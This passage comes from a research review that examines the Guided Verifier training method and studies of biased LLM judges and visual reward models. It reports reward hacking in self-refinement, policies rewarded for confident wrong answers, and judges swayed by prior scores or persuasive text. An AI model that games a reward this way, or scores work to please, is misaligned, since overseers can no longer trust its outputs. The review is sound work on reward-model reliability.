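The full system beats plain GRPO on every benchmark, by 3.3 points on MathVerse and 4.8 on MMMU, but only the guided policy had a verifier correcting it during the test. Sun and colleagues describe a way to test the guided policy without the verifier, but their tables include no results for that test or for a plain GRPO policy with a verifier. Without both results, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from what the policy learned in training and how much from the verifier's corrections at test time. The missing results would also test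 the prediction that the policy becomes independent.

In the other rows, adding the trained verifier to the base model raises MathVerse by only 0.4 points and MMMU by 1.8, which suggests that help at test time does little for a policy that has not learned to use it. The untrained verifier has mixed effects. Sun and colleagues say it improves MathVista from 67.31 to 69.75, but the first figure is for geometry and the second for algebra. The geometry score fell from 67.31 to 63.46.

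None of these comparisons varies what the verifier sees. Sun and colleagues' collaborative testing protocol always hides the verifier's earlier guidance, so the results support the method as a whole but don't show whether hiding the guidance helped, had no effect, or did slight harm.

The design is meant to tie scores to the image, and the MathVerse results bear on whether it does. MathVerse presents its problems in several versions that move information from the text into the picture. The guided system beats plain GRPO by 5.3 points on the version with the most text alongside a picture, but scores 42.01 against 42.39 on the vision-only version. With 4-billion-parameter models, the guided system again does better overall, 50.53 against 47.69, but its vision-only score is 40.86 against 47.46. If the verifier had made the policy much better at reading pictures, the largest gains should have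 been on the vision-only version. These figures don't count against separate views as such, since a verifier that reads images poorly would give the same result with shared or separate views.

Changing the verifier model can substantially change the vision-only score. The 8-billion-parameter system scores 48.60 with GPT-4o as the verifier, 6.6 points more than with the CoRe-trained verifier. GPT-4o may do better because its mistakes differ from the policy's, but coming from a different model family is not enough, since verifiers from the Llama and InternVL families gave 41.50 and 41.75. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash also did better than the CoRe-trained verifier on MathVerse as a whole, with 52.34 and 53.55 respectively, but worse on MMMU, with 71.11 and 65.00.

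Sun and colleagues also used the policy as its own verifier, letting checkpoints saved at five points in its training each guide the final policy. The step 0 checkpoint, saved before any reinforcement learning, gave the best results of the five, with 49.62 on MathVerse and 69.56 on MMMU, compared with 49.44 and 67.22 for the step 240 checkpoint. If better reasoners made better verifiers, the later checkpoints should have helped more. The CoRe-trained verifier outperformed all five checkpoints.

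Sun and colleagues conclude from this that verification is a separate ability from reasoning, but the results may partly reflect premature stopping. They report that the checkpoint from step 120 often identified a flaw correctly and then sent the stop marker, which ended the conversation before the policy could fix anything. A model that does this can lose points even if it is good at spotting errors. CoRe would train the model to stop doing this, because its dialogues end only after a properly formatted final answer.

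### Putting the guidance back

The comparison relevant to the input view tracks accuracy during training. With the normal design, accuracy reaches its peak of 0.75 at step 180. The variants that include verifier responses peak at 0.70 and 0.71. At step 240, the normal verifier uses an average of 327 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), compared with 391 for the variant that includes its previous responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that the extra context adds computation without improving performance.

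Sun and colleagues do not define the two variants. One might add only the latest response and the other all of them, or the difference might be something else. It is also unclear which model reads the added text. It is probably the verifier, since the usage figures are for verifier tokens. But the paper says only that responses are added to "the model context", and in its first formula for guided reasoning the policy reads the whole history of guidance instead of the latest piece. A variant that restored this history to the policy would therefore also fit the description. It would show how much old guidance a policy can use, but not what a verifier should read.

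The measure is also unclear. Sun and colleagues call it classification accuracy, which could mean the share of final answers that are correct or the share of steps that the verifier judges correctly. The first seems more likely, because they then discuss the trade-off between cost and the performance of the whole model. They don't name the dataset, and the description doesn't mention repeated runs or error bars.

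A gap of four or five points could be due to chance if the test set is small. If each accuracy came from a separate sample of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between 0.75 and 0.71 would be about 4.4 points, so a 4-point gap would be unremarkable. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 2 points and the gap more convincing. Using the same questions for all the variants would usually make the comparison more precise. But two reinforcement learning runs can differ by chance even with identical settings, and the size of that variation cannot be estimated from a single run per variant. The reported figures are also peak accuracies, and the peak of a noisy curve tends to overstate the model's typical accuracy.

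Even if the gap is real and the variants did change the verifier's input, confirmation bias might not be the cause. The same call to the verifier produces both the score and the next guidance, so a different input can change either. Earlier responses might make the verifier repeat itself or keep addressing an error that the policy has already fixed. The policy would then get worse guidance and reach fewer correct answers, even if every score were unbiased. A longer input could also worsen the verifier's output, whatever the input contained.

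The token counts are weak evidence that the verifier's writing changed. The system prompt in CoRe is about 399 words long, which is more than 327 tokens, so the count can't cover the verifier's full input. If it covers the verifier's output, the verifier wrote about 20% more when it could see its previous responses. It could have written longer comments or taken more turns, and either would affect the policy independently of any bias in the verifier's scores.

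Confirmation bias leads to a more specific prediction, which the published comparison does not test but a much smaller experiment could. Researchers would collect turns in which the policy followed wrong guidance, then have the same frozen verifier score each turn with and without the guidance. If the bias is real, the verifier should pass more of these turns when it can read the guidance, and the difference should be smaller for turns that follow correct guidance. The published comparison also does not isolate the effect on training. A designer could do so by calling the verifier twice per turn, once with the full history to write guidance and once without the guidance to score the turn.

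### Which input the training favoured

A verifier trained on one kind of input may do worse on another simply because the new input is unfamiliar, so it matters whether the training examples included the verifier's own earlier turns. The paper contains conflicting evidence on this.

In the section on training, Sun and colleagues define the verifier's input as the image, the question, the earlier reasoning steps and the current step. That list omits guidance, so it matches the input the verifier gets later. But they describe each CoRe example as a system prompt followed by alternating messages from solver and verifier. In the usual way of training on such a dialogue, the model learns to write each reply with all the preceding messages in its input, including its own earlier replies.

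The length settings suggest that each training example contained a whole dialogue. Sun and colleagues removed dialogues longer than 28,000 tokens and set the maximum length of a training example at 28,699, just enough for the longest remaining dialogue. Their toolkit, LLaMA-Factory, can also handle conversational history. Instructions from Qwen, the team behind the base model, describe an optional field for earlier rounds that holds the model's previous replies, but for a different data format from the one Sun and colleagues chose. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a script could have removed the verifier's turns before training.

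If the verifier was trained on single steps without guidance, the comparison favours separate views, because the variants give the verifier a kind of input it was not trained on. Their lower accuracy might disappear with a verifier trained for the shared view.

Training on whole dialogues would reverse the handicap. The verifier would have learned with its own guidance in view and then had to work without it, so the normal design would have won despite the less familiar input. That would be better evidence for separate views, but it would also suggest that the bias came partly from the data. About 95% of the labelled steps in CoRe are valid, and most of them come after a piece of guidance. A model trained on such dialogues could easily learn that a step that follows the guidance is almost always right. In the previous section's formula, the verifier would have learned a large compliance weight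 $w$ from the data. It might learn a smaller one from dialogues with more bad guidance, so hiding the guidance would matter less.

Training one verifier on each format and testing both with each kind of input would separate these explanations. Because only one verifier was trained and its training format is uncertain, the result is better evidence for hiding the guidance in this system than for a general rule.

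### What a clean input did not prevent

The published transcripts show the normal verifier making mistakes that hiding its guidance could not have prevented. The transcripts are abridged, and some of the models' text is replaced by summaries, so they illustrate these mistakes but can't show how common each one is.

In its first turn on the baseball problem, the policy wrote that the four buckets held equal numbers of balls, followed by the question of how many were in one. The verifier scored this turn 0 because it contained no count, and its feedback was to get the number from the image and multiply it by four. When the policy then gave the count as 6 instead of 5, the verifier scored the turn 1, with the comment that the policy had correctly identified the number. The verifier also accepted the final answer of 24.

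In the transcript, the policy wrote 6 before any guidance had mentioned a number of balls per bucket, and the verifier then wrongly endorsed it. Sun and colleagues instead present this as a case of misguided correction, in which the verifier invents a visual detail and forces it on a policy that may have been on the right path. At that point, the two input views would have differed only in an instruction to look at the image, so reading its earlier guidance would have given the verifier no information about the count. At the last turn, a shared view would also have included the verifier's own statement that 6 was correct. That might have made the verifier even more likely to accept 24, but it accepted 24 without seeing that statement.

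The transcript doesn't show whether the verifier miscounted the balls itself or accepted the policy's count of 6. It would help to give the verifier the image without the policy's reasoning and ask how many balls are in a bucket. If it answered five, the policy's claim had influenced it, and the remedy would be to have the verifier read the image before it sees the policy's reading. An answer of six would point to a problem with its visual perception, which changing the text input is unlikely to fix.

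In training, the same conversation would receive 0 for the answer, about 0.067 from the verifier and 0.1 for format. This reward is low, but if all eight solutions in a group were wrong, it would still be higher than that of any equally well formatted solution of the same length in which the verifier flagged two turns. The policy could then learn to prefer a confident miscount to an answer whose errors the verifier flagged.

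The verifier's scores can also contradict its own comments. In the circle problem whose answer is 35°, the policy reached 35° using a rule it made up. The CoRe-trained verifier commented that the reasoning relied on a hallucinated theorem, but gave the turn a score of 1. It then suggested that the policy choose between 35° and 55° based on how the angle looked. The policy kept 35° without deriving it, and the verifier approved. The reward uses only the scores, so in training the conversation would have counted as flawless.

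The verifier makes one more mistake in the baseball transcript, and the separation may have caused it. At test time, the policy's system prompt limits its first reply to restating the problem and asking one clarifying question, and forbids it to start calculating. The policy complied. The verifier, which doesn't see that prompt, marked the turn as a hallucination because the policy had not yet solved anything. A verifier that had seen the rule would have had a reason to pass the turn. But the hidden rule can't be the whole explanation, because in the bar chart example from the start, the policy also opened with a question and no values, and the verifier gave that turn a 1. The prompt for reinforcement learning has no such rule about the first reply, so this clash would arise at test time and not during training.

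## Experiments on judges that see earlier feedback or scores

When Sun and colleagues put earlier verifier responses back into the model context, accuracy peaked lower, but they could not tell from this comparison whether the scores had become biased or the advice had become worse. Several experiments on text come closer to isolating the effect on scores, because the judge scores the same work each time and only the record of earlier feedback, scores or verdicts in its input changes. Any consistent difference in the scores must come from that record.

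### When author and judge share a history

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, act as both author and judge of college application essays, with a different system prompt for each role. They started with 23 essays written by people. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the current essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and wrote feedback, which the author used to revise the essay. The model was not trained during the experiment, so any reward hacking had to come from the text in its input.

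Human annotators then rated every version using the same rubric. Three people scored each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series of edits. The GPT-3.5 judge scored the original essays much as people did, but it scored the rewritten ones much higher. Human ratings fell in the last round, but the judge's scores did not. Human ratings rose steadily, as the judge's scores did, only for grammar and punctuation.

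To find out what caused the gap, Pan and colleagues varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds.

| Rounds the author saw | Rounds the judge saw | Gap between GPT-3.5's scores and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Clear, and larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

The length of the history can't explain the overall pattern, although it made the gap worse when the histories matched. The pair with one round each had the least to read but still had a clear gap, while the mixed pairs, in which one role read three rounds, did not. Pan and colleagues suggest that a model playing both roles from the same text misreads the rubric in the same way in each, so the author drifts towards whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

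This is evidence for giving the two models different views, but it only partly fits the confirmation-bias argument. Under that argument, a judge that reads three rounds of its own feedback should drift regardless of what the author sees, but the judge did not drift significantly when the author saw only one round. The judge also saw at least one earlier round in all four combinations, so the experiment did not test a judge that sees none of its earlier feedback.

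In a control closer to a verifier with separate views, Pan and colleagues had the same model score each essay with the same rubric but no history. Its scores stayed close to the human ratings on essays that the judge with a history overrated. However, the author never received feedback from this control or revised to raise its scores, so a judge without history could still drift if its own feedback guided the revisions.

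With only 23 essays, a gap can lose significance because it shrank or because the sample is too small to detect it. Testing directly whether the gap differed between matched and mixed histories would be more convincing than testing each separately. The effect was also weaker in GPT-4. Its scores were above the human ratings in the middle rounds, but the human ratings then rose too. The finding about matched histories therefore applies mainly to GPT-3.5.

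One published GPT-3.5 run shows how a judge might reward an author for following its suggestions. The judge gave an essay about leading a school team 7 for depth and suggested exploring how the experience had shaped the writer's leadership style. The author reworded the opening and added two closing sentences saying that the experience had shaped the writer's understanding of leadership and influenced their style. The judge raised depth to 9 and praised the deeper reflection. In the next round, the author returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered depth to 8 and the score for details from 9 to 7. Since identical text can lose two points between rounds, the earlier rise could be partly noise. Measuring this bias takes many repeated scores of the same text.

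### A low score from an earlier round

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) collected such scores in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Anchoring is the pull of an earlier score or opinion on a later judgement that should not depend on it. In the classic demonstration with people, participants saw a spun wheel stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that are African. Their estimates were 25% after seeing 10 and 45% after seeing 65.

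For the main experiment, GPT-5.2 wrote 20 answers of competent but unexceptional quality, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight other models judged each answer on a scale from 0 to 5, where 4 or more counted as acceptance. They did so under three conditions:

- The judge read the task, the answer and the rubric.
- It also read a note that the answer was a revision.
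- It read that note with an attempt number and a prior score.

The prior score was a random number below 3.99, so it contained no information about the answer, but the prompt presented it as a real earlier evaluation. Kapetanovic and colleagues made 100 calls for each combination of model, answer, condition and temperature, with four temperature settings. These 192,000 calls produced 185,271 valid scores. The table compares the prior-score condition with the no-history condition.

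| Judge | Average change in score | Change in acceptance rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

Seven judges' scores fell towards the prior scores by more than the uncertainty over the choice of texts would explain. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, and the acceptance changes for the two larger Llama models could be due to chance. Scores fell by only 0.05 on average for code review, but by between 0.28 and 0.34 for the other three kinds of task. The largest fall was on factual questions, which can also be checked, so being able to check the work does not seem to be enough to prevent anchoring.

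All the prior scores were below the acceptance mark, so the experiment can't show whether judges were drawn towards a particular number or reacted to learning that the work had failed before. For one creative-writing answer, a reaction to the earlier failure fits the results better. GPT-4.1 gave the answer 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also gave a prior score. Whether that prior score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. On one of the summaries, however, each additional point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27. The attempt number appeared only alongside the prior score, so it may have caused some of the measured effect.

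Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1 on 441 real cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. A smaller model had already labeled each case, and people had established the right labels. On the 222 cases the smaller model got wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 48 times without history but only 25 times, or 48% fewer, when it could see the wrong label. For the 219 cases the smaller model got right, the researchers attached a randomly chosen wrong label, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without history, it switched to the wrong label it was shown in 17 (10.18%).

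They tried asking the judge to reason through the criteria step by step and, separately, warning it to disregard the earlier information. On one summary scored by GPT-4.1, neither removed the effect. The history lowered scores by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.46 with the warning. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but scores still fell when any prior score was present. The warning worked better on the 219 messaging cases, where accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. In the other group, however, seeing the old label cut the share of errors GPT-4.1 corrected from 29.7% to 22.5% even with the warning. A designer who wants to use a warning instead of separate views would therefore have to test it on the specific verifier and task.

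The low prior scores reduced the judges' ratings, whereas the shared history in the essay experiment inflated them. Giving a reward model the same input as the policy could therefore make its rewards too low or too high, and the worry about rewarding obedience concerns only rewards that are too high. For example, the Guided Verifier rejected the correct angle of 40° once and then passed it, without seeing its earlier rejection. The messaging results suggest that it would have been less likely to pass the angle if it had seen that rejection.

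### Earlier verdicts on other work

In the anchoring study, the judge saw an earlier score for the same work it was judging. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether a judge's earlier verdicts on other items also affect its next verdict, and called the result the accumulated message effect on LLM judgments. The experiment used three yes-or-no questions: whether some code is ready for production, whether a forum comment is appropriate, and whether a meal is a healthy choice.

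Twelve models judged items from a set of 63, either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier exchanges. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. They were also accurate, so a history of mostly "no" answers contained mostly bad items. Repeating each condition ten times took 84,088 calls.

A model's most common answer differed with and without a history in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because the models sampled their answers at random, although their repeated answers to the same item without a history agreed about 97% of the time. Relative to its spread, the average shift was more than twice as large on items where a model had been highly uncertain as on items where it had always given the same answer.

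Five turns of history shifted the verdicts about as much as fifty did. In a follow-up with two models, five one-sided turns had a similar effect whether they came at the start, at the end or scattered through a fifty-turn conversation. The shortness of Guided Verifier conversations may therefore do little to prevent such shifts, though Temkit did not test histories of fewer than five turns.

Most of the shift came from the earlier judgments in the input rather than from its extra length. In another follow-up on the code questions, Temkit replaced 50 evenly split judgments with 50 factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France. The shift fell from 30 percentage points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

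The direction of the effect is less certain. Temkit writes that history pulls models towards "no", particularly when it is negative, but the published figures suggest the opposite. The bias score is

$$BS = P(r^* \mid \text{history}) - P(r^* \mid \text{no history})$$

where $r^*$ is "no" for negative and evenly split histories and "yes" for positive ones. The average scores are −0.113 for negative histories, −0.101 for evenly split ones and +0.053 for positive ones. By this definition, "no" became about 11 points less likely after a negative history and 10 points less likely after an evenly split one, while "yes" became about 5 points more likely after a positive history. All three shifts are towards "yes".

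Other results in the paper agree with the formula. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B assigned higher probabilities to "yes" after both negative and positive histories. In the five examples printed for Nano, the model answered "no" all ten times without history and "yes" all ten times after a mostly negative history.

If the formula is right, most of these models became more lenient when they saw a record of past judging, and a record of rejections had the strongest effect. This might be because borderline code looks better after a run of terrible code. Earlier verdicts can change later ones whatever the sign of the effect, but we need the sign to predict whether a shared history would inflate or lower rewards.

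### A reviewer that also reads the prompt

A reward model that saw the same input as the policy would also see the policy's prompt. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each containing five planted errors. The model reviewed them in fresh sessions, reading either the finished work alone or the work and the prompt that had generated it.

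A reviewer that saw only the work had an F1 score of 28.6, against 23.8 for one that also saw the prompt. F1 combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the reviewer reports. The difference, averaged over three runs, was not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.057). In the third run, the reviewer that saw the prompt scored higher, 26.9 to 23.7.

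Song withdrew several stronger claims in the revised version. In the original, Song reported that the reviewer without the prompt ranked first in every run, but that reviewer ranked first in only one. Song also excluded a run of the condition where the model reviewed its work in the same session that produced it, because 92% of the recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Without that run, a fresh review has no clear advantage over a single review in the original session.

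One result that did hold up was that a fresh review scored higher than a second review in the original session, where the model could read its first review (28.6 to 21.7). That second review is closer to a verifier reading its own feedback, but it was in Korean while the fresh one was in English, and its input also contained the whole production history. The comparison with and without the prompt doesn't have the language problem, since both reviews were in English.

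Even a firm result from that comparison would be weak evidence about the effect of misleading instructions. The prompts did not include instructions to make the planted errors, so a reviewer that knew the prompt had no reason to mistake an error for following instructions.

### Related tests on judges of images

In a related experiment, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 vision-language judges an image, a question and a proposed answer, with or without a supporting explanation. The questions covered medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models invent details.

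On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation. They rejected 29.7% when the answer came with a plain justification, 28.6% when it came with the reasoning that had produced it, and 29.9% when it came with a deliberately persuasive argument. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without.

The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% with a plain justification compared with 23.3% without one. Overall accuracy therefore hardly changed. Cai and colleagues separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general readiness to accept, using

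$$d' = z(\text{CRR}) - z(\text{IRR}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{CRR}) + z(\text{IRR})\,]$$

where CRR is the share of wrong answers rejected, IRR is the share of correct answers rejected, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means more leniency. Applied to the average rates above, the formulas give a $d'$ of about 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with a plain one, while $c$ falls from about −0.46 to −0.84. The judges became more lenient without becoming clearly worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

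The explanation made the judges more lenient only when it supported the answer. Generic text made them slightly stricter, and reasoning from a different question made all 14 stricter. A policy's reasoning explains its own answer, and a verifier normally reads that reasoning whether or not it sees the same input as the policy, so hiding the guidance from the verifier does not remove this influence.

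An opinion from outside the policy can also affect image judges. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) asked five judges to rate edited images for instruction following, quality and preservation of detail. Adding a made-up majority opinion to the prompt raised all five judges' ratings on all three criteria. The low prior scores in the anchoring study had the opposite effect.

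The changes were sometimes small compared with the judges' ordinary variation. Kimi K2.5's ratings changed by 0.5 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, about twice the change Huang and colleagues saw when they added no opinion. Gemini 3.5's ratings changed by about 1.8 points with an added opinion and by 1.5 to 1.75 points in a control that added nothing, so a single before-and-after comparison would be almost useless for measuring the opinion's effect on Gemini.

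The source of an opinion may matter more than its wording. In *GradeTrap* (Dessai, 2026), three vision-language models answered questions shown on an image of a worksheet. Each question had two defensible answers. The student's answer box contained the answer that the model normally preferred, and a card beside the box contained the other. The prompt told the models to ignore both answers.

On 45 shared questions, the three models chose the card's answer 5.4% of the time when the card was headed "alternative answer", 12.3% when the heading attributed the answer to a teacher, and 24.9% when the card was labeled as the official key. The answer's wording and position stayed the same. Naming a peer in the heading had an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

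These results make it more plausible that a false count would influence a verifier differently as its own earlier statement than as a claim by the policy. They don't show that a verifier treats its earlier statements as an official key, and the models in Dessai's experiment were choosing answers, not scoring steps. There is more direct evidence from text, where Song reports Ken Tsui's finding that 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. If verifiers share this weakness, showing them their own guidance is riskier than showing them the same words attributed to someone else.

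### Carrying the results over to visual steps

An image gives a verifier evidence that does not depend on the history, but being able to read the image protects the verifier only partly. Cai and colleagues included easy questions that their judges answered correctly 93% of the time on average. The judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers to these questions when they saw no explanation, and 77% when they saw a persuasive one. This 7-point drop was smaller than the 12.5-point drop that persuasive arguments caused on the main questions, and Temkit also found larger shifts where models were uncertain. A shared history would therefore probably change fewer scores on a clear bar chart than on a crowded one.

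A change in scores affects GRPO training only if it differs between solutions in the same group. Suppose a judge that sees no history would give four equally good solutions 4.4 each. If seeing a low earlier score lowers each score by 0.41, the average effect for GPT-4.1, all four advantages are still zero.

If the judge sees a low earlier score for only two of the solutions, those two scores fall to 3.99 and the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then reinforces two solutions over two others of the same quality because the judge saw low earlier scores for the other two. Such differences are likely among guided solutions, since each has its own record of approvals, objections and advice.

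The size of the anchoring effect is harder to apply to ordinary use because the experiments used uninformative or wrong anchors. Kapetanovic and colleagues never showed GPT-4.1 a correct earlier label on the messaging cases. In ordinary use, the smaller model's labels would be right about half the time, and seeing a correct label would probably help. On the cases where the smaller model had erred, seeing its wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 10.4 percentage points. To offset this, correct labels would have to raise accuracy on the other cases by about 10.5 points, from 76.3% to nearly 87%. That is not implausible, since the wrong labels raised GPT-4.1's agreement with them by 15.8 points.

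Sharing the policy's history with a verifier could therefore make the verifier more accurate on average but still harm training. The added errors would fall mainly where earlier feedback was wrong, and the policy has just acted on that feedback. Average accuracy would not show this, so a test of a shared view should report separate error rates for correct and incorrect feedback.

Guidance also differs from everything these experiments added to the judge's input. An earlier score is an opinion, whereas guidance such as "read the two bars and add them" can explain why the policy's next step is short or incomplete. A designer could show a verifier its earlier comments but withhold its earlier scores. This would remove the kind of anchor that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested, but a comment that a wrong count is correct would still reveal the earlier verdict.

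## Tests of whether visual reward models use the image

The argument for separate views assumes that a verifier that can't see the guidance will check the policy's steps against the image. But a verifier can receive an image and still base its score almost entirely on the text, and hiding the guidance would then do little for grounding. Researchers have tested for this by removing, replacing or editing the image and measuring how much the scores change.

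### Removing the image

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, built reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, by replacing the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a single score. Each training example was a pair of answers to a question about an image, with one answer marked as better. For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$$

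where the two $r$s are the scores and $\sigma$ turns their difference into a probability that the better answer wins.

The pairs came from three datasets. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated the answers; in RLHF-V, people corrected a model's mistakes; and in POVID, the worse answers are good answers with invented details inserted. Li and colleagues trained and tested reward models on each dataset with and without the images. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the better answer got the higher score.

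| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Without images | With images | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| With images | Without images | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Models that never received images were on average only 1.2 points less accurate than standard models. Removing the images from a standard model's input at test time lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points.

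A model might use an image when it has one and rely on the wording when it doesn't, so this result alone doesn't prove that the standard models ignored the images. But the standard models also did badly on unfamiliar data with the images present. Their average accuracy fell from 91.4% on the dataset they were trained on to 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID scored 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing.

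Li and colleagues attribute much of this drop to text-only shortcuts, patterns in the wording of answers that let a reward model score well without using the image. In POVID, the invented details were often irrelevant to the question, so a model could learn to mark down answers with irrelevant description without checking whether it was true. Answer length explains only a small part of the problem, because the text-only models stayed accurate when the better answer was the longer one as often as the shorter one.

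To measure the effect of the shortcuts, the researchers used a text-only model trained on the same data to split each unfamiliar test set into pairs it got right and pairs it got wrong. The standard models, which had the images, were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. Some of those pairs may be hard for any model, which would account for part of the gap, but its size suggests that the standard models had mostly learned the same text patterns.

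*VCap* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a reward that scores image captions by comparing them with a reference image and a reference caption. Retraining without the reference image lowered the average result on one benchmark by 0.48 points, while retraining without the reference caption lowered it by 3.87 points.

Li and colleagues' models scored whole answers, but a step verifier could learn shortcuts too. Nearly all the labeled steps in CoRe are valid, so the Guided Verifier could have done well in training by learning what a valid step usually sounds like. Rescoring the same steps without the images would show how much the verifier depends on them.

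### Training on cases where the text misleads

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose uses a text-only model to find the training pairs for which wording is not enough.

1. They start with two identical copies of the reward model. The main copy gets the images and the other gets only the text.
2. For each training pair, they compute the loss of both copies, $L_{\text{main}}$ and $L_{\text{text}}$.
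3. They give the pair the weight $L_{\text{text}} / (L_{\text{main}} + L_{\text{text}})$.
4. They multiply the main copy's loss by this weight and update the model, treating the weight as a fixed number.
5. After training, they discard the text-only copy, so the finished reward model costs no more to run than a standard one.

Suppose the main copy gives the better answer a 67% chance of winning in each of two pairs, so its loss is about 0.40 on both. In the first pair, the text-only copy gives the better answer a 90% chance, so its loss is about 0.11 and the pair's weight is 0.21. In the second, the text-only copy gives it only a 20% chance, so its loss is about 1.61 and the weight is 0.80. The second pair therefore counts almost four times as much as the first.

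This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell by 1.2 points. Smaller versions, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points. The gap between pairs the text-only model got right and pairs it got wrong shrank in all six combinations of training and test data, as it should if the method reduces reliance on shortcuts.

Li and colleagues also used the reward models to select the highest-rated of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B, a milder form of the optimization that reinforcement learning performs. They found that selecting by a reward that relies on shortcuts can be worse than taking an answer at random. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of varied visual questions, the policy scored 43.4 without selection, 39.9 with selection by the standard model trained on RLHF-V, and 44.5 with selection by the reweighted version. On another benchmark,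 the standard model trained on POVID lowered the score from 73.3 to 69.6, while its reweighted version raised it to 73.8.

### Reading the image correctly and scoring the text anyway

Removing an image tests whether a judge reacts to its absence, not whether the judge uses its content. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, compared blank images with images from other problems. Four proprietary judges changed their verdicts in 77% of cases when the image was blank and 57% when it came from another problem. Four open general-purpose judges showed the opposite pattern, changing 24% of verdicts with a blank image and 41% with the wrong one. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges, tests black images and unrelated images separately.

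Khanbayov and Kurban's main test was more precise. They took correct reasoning, changed one claim about the image to make it false, and then edited the image to make that claim true. The image edit left the reasoning unchanged, so a judge that relied on the image should have changed its verdict. They measured how often verdicts changed, then subtracted how often they changed after an irrelevant edit. In a separate test on the original image, they checked whether the judge scored the correct reasoning above the version with the false claim.

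On the two larger datasets, the typical judge responded to only about 54% of the edits to details that it could read in the original image. A judge may also fail this test because the edit is hard to see. On a set of 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision detected every false claim about the original images but never changed its verdict after an edit. The second result alone would wrongly suggest that it ignored the images. Most of the nine judges were a generation old, and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did best on both tests.

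A tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, is more relevant to the Guided Verifier because Sun and colleagues trained their verifier from it. Khanbayov and Kurban held this model out until the end to check their predictions. On 100 chart questions, it scored the correct reasoning above the false version only 21% of the time, and its verdicts hardly followed the edits. Ties counted as failures, so the 21% doesn't mean that it usually preferred the false version. Training on CoRe may also have improved the verifier, but it started from a model that often failed to separate a right chart reading from a wrong one.

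A judge can fail this way because it misreads the image, or because it reads the image correctly but accepts the text anyway. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* by asking judges to compare a correct response with a copy in which one visual detail was wrong, and then asking them about that detail directly.

| Judge | Misread the detail, % of comparisons | Read it correctly but judged wrongly, % | All errors, % |
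|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0 | 16.4 | 30.5 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4 | 14.1 | 23.5 |
| Flex-Judge after Park and colleagues' training | 6.7 | 7.6 | 14.3 |

In more than half of their errors, the untrained judges had already answered the direct question correctly. This measure is imperfect, because a judge that answers a short question correctly may still misread the same detail when judging a long response. The method would still help with cases like the miscounted baseballs.

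Like Li and colleagues, Park and colleagues focused their remedy on cases where fluent text is misleading. They made about 3,000 training sets, each containing a correct response and two altered copies, one with a false visual detail but sound reasoning and one with both a false detail and bad reasoning. They rewarded the judge for ranking the three in that order. Both kinds of error became less common, and the drop in misreadings suggests that some of them had also come from too little attention to the image.

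### Answers that follow the reasoning instead of the evidence

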